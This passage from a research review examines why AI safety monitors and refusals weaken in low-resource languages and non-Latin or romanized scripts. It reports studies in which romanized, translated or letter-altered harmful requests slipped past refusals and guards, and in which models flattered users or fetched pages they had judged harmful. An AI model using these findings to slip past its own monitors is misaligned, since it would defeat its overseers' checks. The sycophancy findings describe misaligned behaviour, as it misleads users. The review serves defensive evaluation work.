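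- The third differs by 10 units in the other language, for a similar reason.

The differences are (3, 10, 0) and (3, 0, 10), so the retained component is 9/109, or 8%. If the three numbers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, a probe that reads only the first number has an AUROC of 0.98 in both languages. A difference-of-means probe trained on the English prompts would have an AUROC of only 0.73 in the other language, because it puts most of its weight on the second number, which has the same average for harmful and harmless prompts in that language.

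Oppong and colleagues may have had this problem. Their harmful prompts come mainly from one collection, but their safe prompts come from four datasets, one each for English, Twi and Amharic and a fourth for both Hausa and Swahili. The safe Twi prompts, for example, come from a collection of parallel sentences for translation. The differences between averages therefore reflect the style and topic of each dataset as well as harm.

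The same problem affects the comparison of literal and culturally adapted prompts. The two versions differed from the safe prompts in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means identical directions). But both were compared with the same safe prompts, so any mismatch between the datasets would appear in both differences and make them look alike.

Results from the other studies support this reading. For Swahili in Qwen2.5, Oppong and colleagues found a retained component of −1.1%, while Balani and Panda's English-trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.991 with easy negatives. The studies used different prompts and layers, but the probe would be unlikely to score that high if Swahili had really lost the English signal. For the African languages, Oppong and colleagues report how confident an English-trained probe was that harmful prompts were unsafe, but not its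 AUROC. In Mistral, its confidence was fairly high for Swahili even though the Swahili and English directions pointed slightly away from each other.

Their results show that operators can't assume the average harmful prompt will score above the average safe one when the two come from different sources. They also acknowledge that heavy fragmentation, particularly in Amharic, probably distorts the measurements. Native speakers who talked with the models found corrupted script and meaningless words in the Amharic replies.

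Tsatsos tested the effect of a change in direction more cleanly, though only in English, by training probes on four base models and applying them to later versions of the same models. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027, so a probe can still work after a moderate rotation. The rotations in the African languages were far larger, about 86° for Amharic in Mistral, so this result doesn't show whether probes would still work there.

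### Three languages in Cyrillic

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) compared three low-resource languages written in Cyrillic, using machine-translated prompts and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The silhouette score in the table measures how clearly the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups. It is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely.

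| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

Belarusian was much closer to English than Tajik or Bashkir were, although all three share a script. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which may help the model understand it. The low silhouette scores don't prove that a probe would fail in Bashkir, because the measure uses every number in the activation, including the many unrelated to harm.

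At the layer that worked best for English, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. The two matched better at later layers, while the Tajik and English directions matched better at earlier ones. A probe that reads one fixed layer could therefore miss a signal at another layer. If fragmentation delayed the model's understanding, both languages should have matched English best at later layers, but Ivanova did not compare their token counts. The translations are also uncertain, especially for Bashkir, because the checks relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

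### Probes that read every token

If the last token were the main bottleneck, a monitor that uses all the tokens should have less trouble with fragmented languages. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a toxicity detector of this kind. It uses features from sparse autoencoders, the method that Karne applied to Serbian. The developers counted how often each feature was active in toxic and in clean texts and selected the few whose counts differed most. The detector flags a text if any selected feature is active at any token.

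Features selected on English text gave an F1 above 0.90 on new English text. Without any changes, they also worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The Russian result shows that features can transfer to another script. This detector doesn't depend on the last token, so its poor result in Amharic suggests that the last token isn't the only problem there. Features transferred better overall in the larger of the two models.

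F1 overstates transfer in this test because half of the texts were toxic, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67. Flagging a text for a single active feature also makes false positives more common in scripts that need more tokens for the same text, because each token gives a feature another chance to activate by accident. If that chance were 0.1% per token, the detector would wrongly flag 2.5% of harmless texts with 25 tokens and 18% of those with 200.

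Romanized text may be harder for such detectors. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that text in Latin letters activates largely different language-related features from text in the language's usual script. Features for harm could be more stable across scripts than features that mark a particular language. Karne found encouraging overlap in Serbian, but Serbian is an easier case because the model has seen it in both alphabets.

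*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) averages the activations over all tokens and trains a small neural network on the result. It uses the layer where a sentence is most similar to its translations, relative to unrelated sentences. On four toxicity datasets, this layer averaged 73.4% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for the last layer. The paper covers 73 languages, of which 53 are natural and 20 are artificial encodings of English. The network was trained on half of the 73 and averaged 86.2% accuracy over the 53 natural languages.

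Some test sets in that comparison contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of prompts caught and doesn't measure false positives. Accuracy was 93.8% on one of these sets, MultiJail. On a set of Ukrainian social media posts that includes harmless ones, it was 73.1%, slightly below PolyGuard's 76.1%. Accuracy was generally higher in languages that the underlying model understood better.

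### Thresholds that do not carry over between datasets

A threshold can fail as badly on a new dataset as in a new language. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest and set each threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in that dataset. At the same thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from OR-Bench, another English test set, even though the language, script and tokenizer were unchanged.

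At their default threshold, an estimated 50% probability of harm, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. They flagged at most 3% of everyday Alpaca instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A low false-positive rate on ordinary traffic therefore doesn't mean that a probe will rarely block harmless questions on sensitive topics.

The probes partly detect wording. A classifier given only the prompt text had an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it scored 0.64, slightly below the weakest probe at 0.67, while the strongest probe reached 0.84.

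This limits what resetting a threshold with a few examples can achieve. In their main tests, Aziz and colleagues took the examples for each threshold from the same dataset as the test prompts. They also tried harmful prompts from two other collections, and the best Gemma classifiers had balanced accuracies of 0.93 and 0.90, but the harmless prompts still came from Alpaca. An operator who resets a threshold for Amharic with everyday instructions could still block many harmless questions about medicines or crime. The examples need to include such questions, preferably written by Amharic speakers.

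## Is tokenization the cause?

A monitor can fail in another script for reasons other than tokenization. The underlying model may have seen little text in that script or may not understand the input, the monitor may have had few labeled safety examples in it, or the translated test items may be faulty. These problems tend to occur together because a language with little text online usually also has few tokenizer entries, few labeled examples and weak translation software.

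### What each explanation predicts

Two kinds of experiment help separate the explanations. One rewrites a text in another script without changing the language. The other keeps the characters the same and changes only how they are split into tokens.

| Explanation | Same language, different script | Same string, different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Worse in whichever script takes more tokens | Worse with more tokens |
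| Scarce pretraining text | Worse in the script with less text, whatever the token count | Worse if the model rarely saw that split in training |
| Scarce safety training | Worse in the script with fewer labeled examples, while other tasks hold up | Little change |
| Poor translation | No change, unless the conversion adds errors | No change |
| Poor comprehension | Worse, along with other tasks on the same text | Worse only where comprehension also drops |

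Poor comprehension can itself result from fragmentation or from scarce pretraining text, so evidence for it doesn't count against tokenization.

Both experiments are more confounded than they appear in the table. Splitting a string differently, as Ghosh and Jyothi did, usually makes the tokens less familiar as well as more numerous. Romanizing a text, as Salvin and Hingmire did for COMET, also changes both the familiarity and the number of tokens. Comparing languages doesn't avoid confounding either, since Balani and Panda could not separate fertility from resource level.

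### Tool use in seven languages

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied language models that can fetch web pages. Each model received harmful requests that included a web address and decided whether to fetch the page. An English instruction told the model to check first that the request was appropriate. This decision is the model's own rather than a monitor's score, but it does a similar job to an input filter. Ten models fetched the page for 46.9% of 296 harmful requests in English and for an average of 67.4% in six other languages.

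The table lists each language's increase next to how much text mC4, a public collection of web pages, has in that language. English has 2,733 billion tokens in mC4.

| Language (script) | Web text, billions of tokens | Increase over English, points |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (Chinese) | 39 | 7.0 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 24 | 11.0 |
| Swahili (Latin) | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| Haitian Creole (Latin) | 0.2 | 30.2 |
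| Lao (Lao) | 0.1 | 28.3 |
| Igbo (Latin) | 0.09 | 27.5 |

The average increase was 25.5 points for the three languages written in Latin letters and 15.4 for the other three. The amount of web text in a language predicts the increase much better than script does, with a rank correlation of −0.86 when English is included. The correlation doesn't show whether pretraining text or safety training matters more, since both are probably scarce in the same languages.

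Four commercial models, none of them current, fetched pages for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. They fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so their false-positive rate barely changed. This looks more like a reduced ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones than a shift in scores across all requests.

Nawal and colleagues also tested for an effect of tokenization and found that bytes per character did not predict how often the models fetched pages (r = −0.16). They call this measure fertility, but it depends only on the UTF-8 encoding and is the same for every tokenizer. Igbo, for example, averages only 1.14 bytes per character, but a tokenizer with few Igbo entries could still break its words into many pieces. Seven languages are also too few for a firm result either way, since by the standard formula this correlation is compatible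 with a true one anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7.

In another test, the researchers converted the Hindi and Chinese requests to Latin letters, and the four commercial models fetched pages for more of the harmful ones. The rate rose from 43.4% to 69.7% in Hindi and from 43.9% to 74.4% in Chinese. If the original scripts were the problem, the conversion should have brought the results closer to English instead. The change varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose by about 7 points in both languages, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose by 42.5 points in Hindi and 57.4 in Chinese.

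This is good evidence that non-Latin letters are not the cause in themselves. It is weaker evidence against fragmentation as the cause, because romanized text can take more tokens than the original. That is likely for Chinese, where a tokenizer often has a single token for a whole word, and possible for Hindi on tokenizers that handle Devanagari well. Romanized Chinese also loses information, since many different characters share a romanized spelling.

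### How much comes from translation?

The same study allows a rough estimate of how much translation matters. The researchers translated the requests back into English before the commercial models saw them:

| Language | Pages fetched, original language | Pages fetched, translated back to English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| Hindi | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Swahili | 55.0% | 42.7% |
| Igbo | 73.3% | 50.0% |

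The figure for the English originals was 39.1%. The twice-translated requests were back in English, with English tokens, so any remaining increase must come from changes in wording. For Igbo, the remaining increase is 11 of the 34 points, or about a third. For Chinese and Hindi, it is about as large as the original increase, so changed wording might explain the whole effect. These estimates are probably too high, because the second translation changes the wording further.

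Other checks in the study fit this pattern. With a different translator, the increase for Hindi fell from 4.3 to 1.0 points, while Igbo's fell only from 34.2 to 29.7. Keeping only the 202 Igbo requests that three automatic judges accepted as faithful translations reduced the average increase over all ten models from 27.5 to 23.3 points. Poor translation therefore can't account for most of the effect in Igbo, but it could easily produce a gap of a few points in a language that the models handle well.

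### Unknown tokens

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten language models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, translated by native speakers. Another model, GPT-4o, labeled every reply as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The replies to all 12 versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time. Agreement across 12 languages is a strict test, so this figure makes the models look less consistent than they are. Even if each version independently got the usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would agree only about 12% of the time.

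To test whether tokenization was responsible, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 of the prompts through the IndicBERT and XLM-R tokenizers. Neither produced any unknown tokens, and they used only 1.325 and 1.469 tokens per word of translated text, respectively. The researchers concluded that gaps in script coverage were unlikely to explain the inconsistent labels.

The check is weak evidence about fragmentation in the tested models, which have other tokenizers. Any tokenizer with byte fallback would also score 0% on it, however badly it fragmented the text.

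### Fertility and agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that tokenization causes safety failures. The researchers gave six open models statements of opinion in 38 languages, each with two fixed replies, one agreeing with the user and one declining to agree. A model counted as sycophantic if it gave the agreeing reply the higher average log-probability per token. The sycophancy rate averaged 27% in 19 high-resource languages and 48% in the five languages with the least data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

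In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, the rate was higher in languages with higher fertility. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose tokenizers handle Indian scripts efficiently, had low rates in many Indian languages and high rates in languages such as Khmer. Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence, but these two models had also received more training in the languages where they did well. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a better tokenizer from the effect of more training data.

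A model that can't tell the two replies apart would pick the agreeing one about half the time, and 48% is very close to that. Much of the increase could therefore come from models becoming less able to distinguish the replies, rather than from a growing preference for agreement. This can't explain all of it, because several models went above 70% on safety-critical topics in languages like Khmer and Lao. But the measure is also an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits each reply, as a perplexity filter does. That could create part of the link with fertility.

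The study's regressions predicted the rates better when they included language family and script as well as the amount of data. However, 13 of the 18 scripts appear in only one language each, so the effect of those scripts can't be separated from the effect of anything else peculiar to the language.

### Names in two scripts

*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating token counts from familiarity. It uses 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a stage name and a birth name, each with an established spelling in both Devanagari and Latin letters. The researchers asked language models whether the two names belonged to one person. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. It rejected more than 98% of false pairs in either script.

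Most of this came from a shift in the model's scores. Adding a single constant to the scores raised balanced accuracy on Devanagari names from 0.525 to 0.879. The model also lost some ability to tell the classes apart, with an AUROC 0.037 lower in Devanagari than in Latin letters.

Names took about three times as many tokens in Devanagari as in Latin letters, and the ratio varied from name to name. If splitting names into more tokens were the main cause, the pairs with the highest ratios should have gained the most from the switch to Latin. They did gain more, but the rank correlation between ratio and gain was only 0.146 with Marathi questions and 0.122 with Hindi ones. In Marathi, the quarter of pairs with the lowest ratios gained 60% as much as the quarter with the highest.

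Gopal and colleagues then replaced the Devanagari names with automatic romanizations:

| Form of the names | Average tokens per name | Balanced accuracy, Marathi questions |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 16.5 | 0.537 |
| Five automatic romanizations | 7.7 to 10.4 | 0.523 to 0.548 |
| Established Latin spelling | 5.7 | 0.706 |

The automatic romanizations removed more than half of the extra tokens but brought almost no improvement, while the established spellings brought a large one. The romanizations matched the established spelling for fewer than 5% of names, writing "gamdhi" for "Gandhi", for example. So a familiar spelling seems to matter more than a low token count. Fragmentation could still contribute, because even the shortest romanizations took about a third more tokens than the established names.

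Some of the study's results support a role for fragmentation. When Qwen received a Devanagari name on its own, its internal state best matched the correct Latin-script name for 41% of the names with ten tokens or fewer, but for only 17% of those with 21 or more. However, names with more tokens may also be rarer or longer. Names are also an unusual test, because recognizing a stage name depends on having seen it before. Understanding a request made of ordinary words may depend less on exact spelling.

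### Do models understand the text?

Nawal and colleagues checked comprehension separately by asking each model to summarize every request in English and say whether it was harmful. The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% of Igbo ones. Their high rate of fetching pages for Igbo requests could easily be due to not understanding what the user wanted.

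This explanation doesn't work for the commercial models in Lao. They identified the goal of 94.7% of the requests and labeled 78.7% as harmful, yet fetched the page for 76%. That fetch rate is 37 percentage points higher than in English, and misunderstood requests could account for at most 5 of those points. The models judged most of these requests correctly when that was their only task, but often did not act on that judgment when they also had a tool to use.

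Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, found a similar gap in ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each received 200 harmful requests per language in Arabic, Hindi and English, first in the usual form and then rewritten. The Arabic and Hindi versions were romanized, and the English version had some of its letters replaced. A language model sorted the replies into four groups:

| Version of the request | Refused | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
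|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Arabic, romanized | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Hindi | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Hindi, romanized | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| English | 98.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| English, altered letters | 47.8% | 51.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

When rewriting a request stopped a model from refusing, the model usually replied about something else. Only 1.0% of all the replies contained specific, usable harmful content, so an evaluation that counted every missing refusal as a safety failure would greatly overstate the danger. If scarce safety training were the main problem, the models should have understood the rewritten requests and answered them, which they rarely did.

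The models could nevertheless often identify what a rewritten request meant. Bin Safi showed them each request with four similar candidate meanings and measured the probability of each answer letter, so refusals could not affect the result. With the candidate meanings in English, the five models that passed a check that they could handle this format chose correctly for 47.0% to 75.5% of the romanized requests. When given the same requests in the ordinary way, they had answered or refused only 4% to 44%.

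That comparison exaggerates the gap, because guessing alone gives 25% on the test. If a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly, the share it knows is

known = (share correct − 0.25) / 0.75

With this correction, the gap is still 33 to 45 points in the three Qwen models, but it ranges from −3 to 14 points in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The finding is therefore solid for Qwen and fairly weak for the other two models. Picking the right meaning from four options is also easier than working it out unaided.

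To see whether the models could use what they recognized, Bin Safi asked five of them to convert each rewritten request back to its usual form, then gave them their own conversion as a new request. Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. These are the averages over the five models, with 50 requests in each language:

| Request | Refused as rewritten | Refused after conversion | Refused in usual form |
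|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, romanized | 21.6% | 24.4% | 93.2% |
| Hindi, romanized | 33.2% | 67.2% | 92.8% |
| English, altered letters | 51.2% | 58.8% | 98.8% |

The repair worked well only for Hindi, where the romanization followed a fixed scheme that the models could reverse almost exactly. It hardly helped with Arabic, where the romanization, like that in everyday messages, followed no single standard, and the models made many more errors when converting the requests.

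The Hindi result shows that the romanized text contained much of the information needed for a refusal. It does not show why the models did not use that information, because the conversion changed the script, the tokens and the familiarity of the words together.

How far this applies to monitors depends on their type. A guard model's only task is to judge the text. That is closer to Bin Safi's direct question than to ordinary conversation, so a guard model might make better use of what it can recognize. A probe reads the activations of a model that is processing the request normally, so it may have little to detect if those activations no longer represent the request's meaning.

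### An experiment that would separate the causes

Jung, Kim and colleagues come closest to a decisive test in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2026). They trained 16 encoders from scratch, one for each combination of four sets of eight languages and four written forms. Each encoder had a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the four sets, on one of the tasks, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

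| Written form | Languages in the pretraining data | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Usual script | 64.3% | 57.6% |
| Phonetic symbols | 62.9% | 61.0% |
| Latin letters | 63.5% | 62.3% |
| Latin letters, scrambled differently for each language | 63.1% | 60.9% |

The written form made little difference for languages the encoders had already seen. For new languages, the scrambled text improved results 72% as much as Latin letters did, although scrambling removes nearly all meaningful overlap between languages. Much of the benefit came from avoiding unknown tokens, which don't occur in models with single bytes in their vocabulary.

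Across three tasks, performance correlated weakly with fertility (−0.16) and more strongly with the share of the vocabulary that a text used (0.42). This suggests that fertility may miss part of what matters about a tokenizer. But the tasks did not involve safety, and every change in written form also changed the tokens.

Existing studies have done parts of a better experiment. Kabir and colleagues changed the script of a classifier's training examples while keeping its tokenizer fixed. Regmi and colleagues changed the tokenizer and kept the text the same, but they measured how well the model predicted Nepali rather than how well it detected harm. To identify the cause of a monitor's failures, researchers would need to vary script, vocabulary and segmentation separately on the same harmful and harmless items, and record the monitor's score each time.

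Serbian, with its two closely matched alphabets, would suit this well, because no translation is needed. The experiment could have four steps:

1. Native speakers write harmful requests and hard negatives, and a program converts each one to the other alphabet.
2. Researchers pretrain two models on the same text, half of it in each alphabet. One model's tokenizer has mostly Latin entries and the other's has mostly Cyrillic ones.
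3. They train each model as a guard twice, once with labeled examples in both alphabets and once with the same number in Latin only.
4. Each guard scores every item in both alphabets, with its canonical tokenization and with several alternatives.

Let A(s, v) be the AUROC on text in script s when the vocabulary favors script v, with L for Latin and C for Cyrillic. The effects of fragmentation and script are then

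F = ½ [A(L, L) + A(C, C) − A(L, C) − A(C, L)]

S = ½ [A(L, L) + A(L, C) − A(C, L) − A(C, C)]

Suppose the Latin text has an AUROC of 0.95 with the Latin vocabulary and 0.85 with the Cyrillic one, while the Cyrillic text has 0.80 and 0.90, respectively. Fragmentation then lowers AUROC by 0.10, and Cyrillic script lowers it by 0.05. If the script effect, S, is near zero when the guards are trained on labels in both alphabets but large when they are trained only on Latin ones, scarce safety training is the cause. Repeating the pretraining with less Cyrillic text would measure the effect of pretraining data in the same way.

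Some of the alternative segmentations should have the same number of tokens as the canonical version, so that only the boundaries change, and others should have more. As a control, another pair of models should be trained on varied segmentations from the start, to show how much of any drop in performance comes from unfamiliar boundaries.

AUROC alone would not reveal a score shift, so the researchers should also compare the average score of the harmless items in each condition. Asking the guard a comprehension question about every item would show whether it misclassifies requests that it can interpret.

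The test set would have to be fairly large. With 200 harmful and 250 harmless items, as in XSTest, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.016, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Results also vary between training runs, so the experiment would need several trained copies of each model. Cyrillic letters take only two bytes and include no vowel marks, so a result for Serbian might not hold for Devanagari. Hindi with a reversible romanization would be the natural next test.

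## Repairing a monitor and testing it in each script

Developers can improve a monitor without knowing exactly why it fails in some scripts. Some repairs don't change the text, such as training a guard on several written forms, resetting a probe's threshold with a few labeled examples, or using quantile normalization where the groups are alike. Others change the monitor's input text or how its tokenizer splits it. Developers need to test any repair in each script separately to find out whether it worked.

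### Translating into English first

Most guards work best in English, so an operator can translate other messages into English before checking them. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a system that does this for 132 languages. One module identifies the language and sends English text straight to the guard, while a translation model first converts everything else into English. The 3-billion-parameter guard then writes a short assessment followed by a label. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that ordinary translation models had seen little harmful text, so they trained theirs on translated replies to harmful prompts.

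They tested the system on 500 English texts and on Google's translations of them:

| Test language | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 4% | 1% |
| All others | 70.4% | 35% | 23% |

Both error rates rose, so the system became worse at separating the two classes, and a new threshold wouldn't restore the English results. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. The translation model originally covered 50 languages and stayed weaker in the ones they added, where its average chrF was 39, compared with 57 in the original languages. The test also translated each text into the other language and back, so it provides little evidence about messages that people write themselves.

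For seven languages, there is a comparison with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which reads the original text:

| Language (script) | Accuracy, X-Guard | Accuracy, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| Thai (Thai) | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| German (Latin) | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese (Latin) | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Italian (Latin) | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish (Latin) | 70.8% | 80.6% |
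| French (Latin) | 70.4% | 87.2% |

X-Guard's advantage was largest in the two languages with non-Latin scripts. This is only suggestive, because the two guards were trained differently and the same panel of models labeled both X-Guard's training data and the test. The poor French result is probably specific to this translation model, since French is one of the easier languages for machine translation.

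*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study, provides better evidence because it used text that people had written and labeled. It compared toxicity classifiers with and without translation in 17 languages. Translating first gave a higher AUROC in 13 of 16 languages when the alternative was a classifier trained on a different kind of data from the test data, but in only 3 of 7 when the alternative was trained on the same kind. The comparison favors translation somewhat, because the researchers took the best of many combinations of translator and classifier. With one fixed classifier, translation still scored higher in 12 of 16 languages.

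Translating text before classifying it helped more in languages with more web text and better translations, so it helps least in the languages where monitors tend to be weakest. Some language models also refuse to translate toxic text. Further training on translation reduced Llama 3.1's refusals in every language but improved detection mainly in high-resource ones. An operator has to recognize refusals and handle them separately, because the classifier will label a polite English refusal as harmless.

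Translation also adds delay, because the guard has to wait while the translation model generates one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, a 200-token translation takes two seconds. An output guard that checks every token of a response as the main model generates it can't easily use translation, because the translator often needs the end of a sentence before it can translate the beginning.

Romanized messages create another problem for systems that identify a message's language before translating it. If the system mistakes romanized Hindi for English, the message reaches the guard untranslated. Asking a model to convert the text to its usual script beforehand worked well for Hindi romanized with a fixed spelling scheme, but hardly at all for Arabic.

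### Romanizing all text

Another option is to convert every script to Latin letters, so that a monitor has to handle only one script. The systems in earlier sections that did worse after such a conversion had not been built for romanized text. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) trained small encoders from scratch on romanized text and compared them with encoders trained on the same documents in the original script.

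They used two conversion programs. URoman produces only plain Latin letters, while UConv follows standard schemes with accents and other marks, which preserve more distinctions. The table shows the average score on five language tasks, out of 100:

| Language | Original script | URoman | UConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80.3 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Russian | 81.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
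| Chinese | 78.4 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| Average of all six languages | 79.7 | 78.4 | 79.2 |

Romanizing the text barely reduced performance in Arabic, Hindi and Russian, but reduced it more in Chinese and Japanese. In one comparison, romanized Arabic needed 7% fewer tokens per word, and performance on the tasks was no worse. The average loss was smaller on tasks that classify a whole text, as a guard does, than on tasks that label individual words. None of the five tasks involved safety.

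The main difficulty for a monitor is that people don't spell the way a conversion program does, so a guard trained on converted text would also need examples typed by people. The approach is also expensive because it requires pretraining a new model, and it can't help a probe unless the main model reads romanized text.

### Comparing messages with stored English examples

A much cheaper approach needs no training. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and a multilingual one is supposed to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, stored the vectors of 13,811 unsafe English prompts and compared each new message with all of them. If f(x) is the vector of message x, scaled to length 1, and C is the set of stored vectors, the score is

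s(x) = max f(x) · c, over all c in C

This is the similarity between the message and its closest match, and the filter flags the message if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers tested it on English prompts and on machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic:

| Test set | AUROC, English | AUROC, translations | Caught, English | Caught, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the stored prompts | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
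| Mostly standard attack templates | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The "caught" columns give the share of unsafe prompts flagged when the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The filter works well on standard templates, though the near-perfect AUROC of 0.993 applies only to English. On the more varied prompts in Aegis 2.0, it misses more than 90% of the unsafe ones in every language. It does no better in English, so the weakness comes from matching against examples rather than from the change of language.

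Storing more examples doesn't solve this. An added example can raise a message's score but never lower it, whether the message is harmful or harmless. When Alanova and colleagues used all the stored prompts instead of a quarter of them, detection in English rose from 95% to 98% on the first test set, but the false-positive rate rose from 63% to 80%. With all the prompts, the filter caught 70% of the harmful messages in one set of Arabic translations and wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless ones. If the threshold was the same, the lower rates in Arabic suggest that scores fell because translated prompts match the English examples less closely.

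The embedding model also matters, since two models caught 21.6% and 4.8% of unsafe prompts on one set of Chinese translations, with the same limit on false positives. Each embedding model has its own tokenizer, so this approach doesn't avoid fragmentation. It is probably most useful as a fast first check for copies of known attacks.

### Training on representative languages

Developers can also train a guard on a few languages chosen to represent many others. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, translated one set of prompts into 100 languages and averaged an encoder's internal vectors for each language. They sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages and picked 13 languages from across the groups for training. They trained the guard on machine translations of about 30,000 English examples.

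The larger version of the guard, with 560 million parameters, had an average F1 of 86.3 in English on translated test sets. In 11 languages outside the training set, its average F1 ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese and Slovenian. Script made almost no difference on this test. The six of these languages that use Latin letters averaged 84.9, and the five in other scripts (Georgian, Marathi, Pashto, Sinhala and Thai) averaged 84.6.

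Training also carried over between scripts in a more direct comparison. A guard trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, which uses a form of Bengali script, while one trained on Assamese scored 84.7. In Sindhi, the guard trained on Hindi did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi, 86.1 against 85.6. But the BanglaShield encoder did badly when its training and test texts were in different scripts. That encoder classified text into four levels of harm instead of two, and its test involved romanized text, which may have been less familiar to the base model than standard Assamese or Sindhi.

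The CREST scores are weak evidence about false positives. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two of the six test sets, contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on them. CREST had a much lower F1, 69.8, on a multilingual version of XSTest, which includes safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. If that version has the same mix as the English original (200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones), flagging every prompt would score 61.5.

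The guard was also weaker on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set that was not machine-translated. The larger version scored 56.8, while a competing guard, DuoGuard, scored 76.6. Bansal and Mishra take this as a sign of the gap between translated and natural text. Their grouping gives each language a single position, so it doesn't show whether romanized Hindi belongs near Hindi, near English or in its own group.

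### Changing the vocabulary or reading bytes

If fragmentation is part of the problem, developers can add common words from a neglected script to the tokenizer's vocabulary. Each new token's vector can start as the average of the vectors for its old pieces. Developers then continue training until the model has learned to use the new tokens. In a model with 3,600 numbers per token, 10,000 new tokens add 36 million weights, or twice that if the model uses a separate set of vectors for its output. That is at most about 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model. The extra training is a bigger burden than the added weights, because the model has to relearn words it already knew as new tokens.

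A guard's developers can make this change themselves or start from a base model with a better tokenizer, but a probe's developers usually can't do either because the probe depends on the monitored model's tokenizer.

A model that reads bytes directly has no vocabulary that could favor one script. But Hindi text still takes up to three times as many bytes as English text of the same length, so it needs more computation and fills a fixed window sooner.

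The tokenizer experiments by Regmi and colleagues and by Manodnya and De Nardi, described earlier, are somewhat encouraging. But neither measured safety classification, so they don't show how much a guard would improve.

### Building a test for each script

A test should start with a list of the scripts and romanized forms that people use with the product, ideally taken from real messages. Testing Hindi only in Devanagari would have missed most of the Hindi messages sent to the maternal health service mentioned earlier.

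The next step is to write the same items in every form. *Not Truly Multilingual* (Singh, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 questions about images, written in the three scripts used for Punjabi: Gurmukhi (an Indic script), Shahmukhi (a form of Arabic script) and Latin. Two people created the items, and two paid native speakers of Punjabi or Urdu then checked each one for equal meaning, a correct answer and correct writing in each script. The checkers agreed on at least 98.5% of items for every check. But only one checker was fluent in Gurmukhi, so their perfect agreement on that script means little. A safety test should have two fluent readers for each form.

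Singh and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all three scripts. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly in Gurmukhi but got only 78.1% right in all three. A monitor's developers could report the same measure separately for harmful and harmless items.

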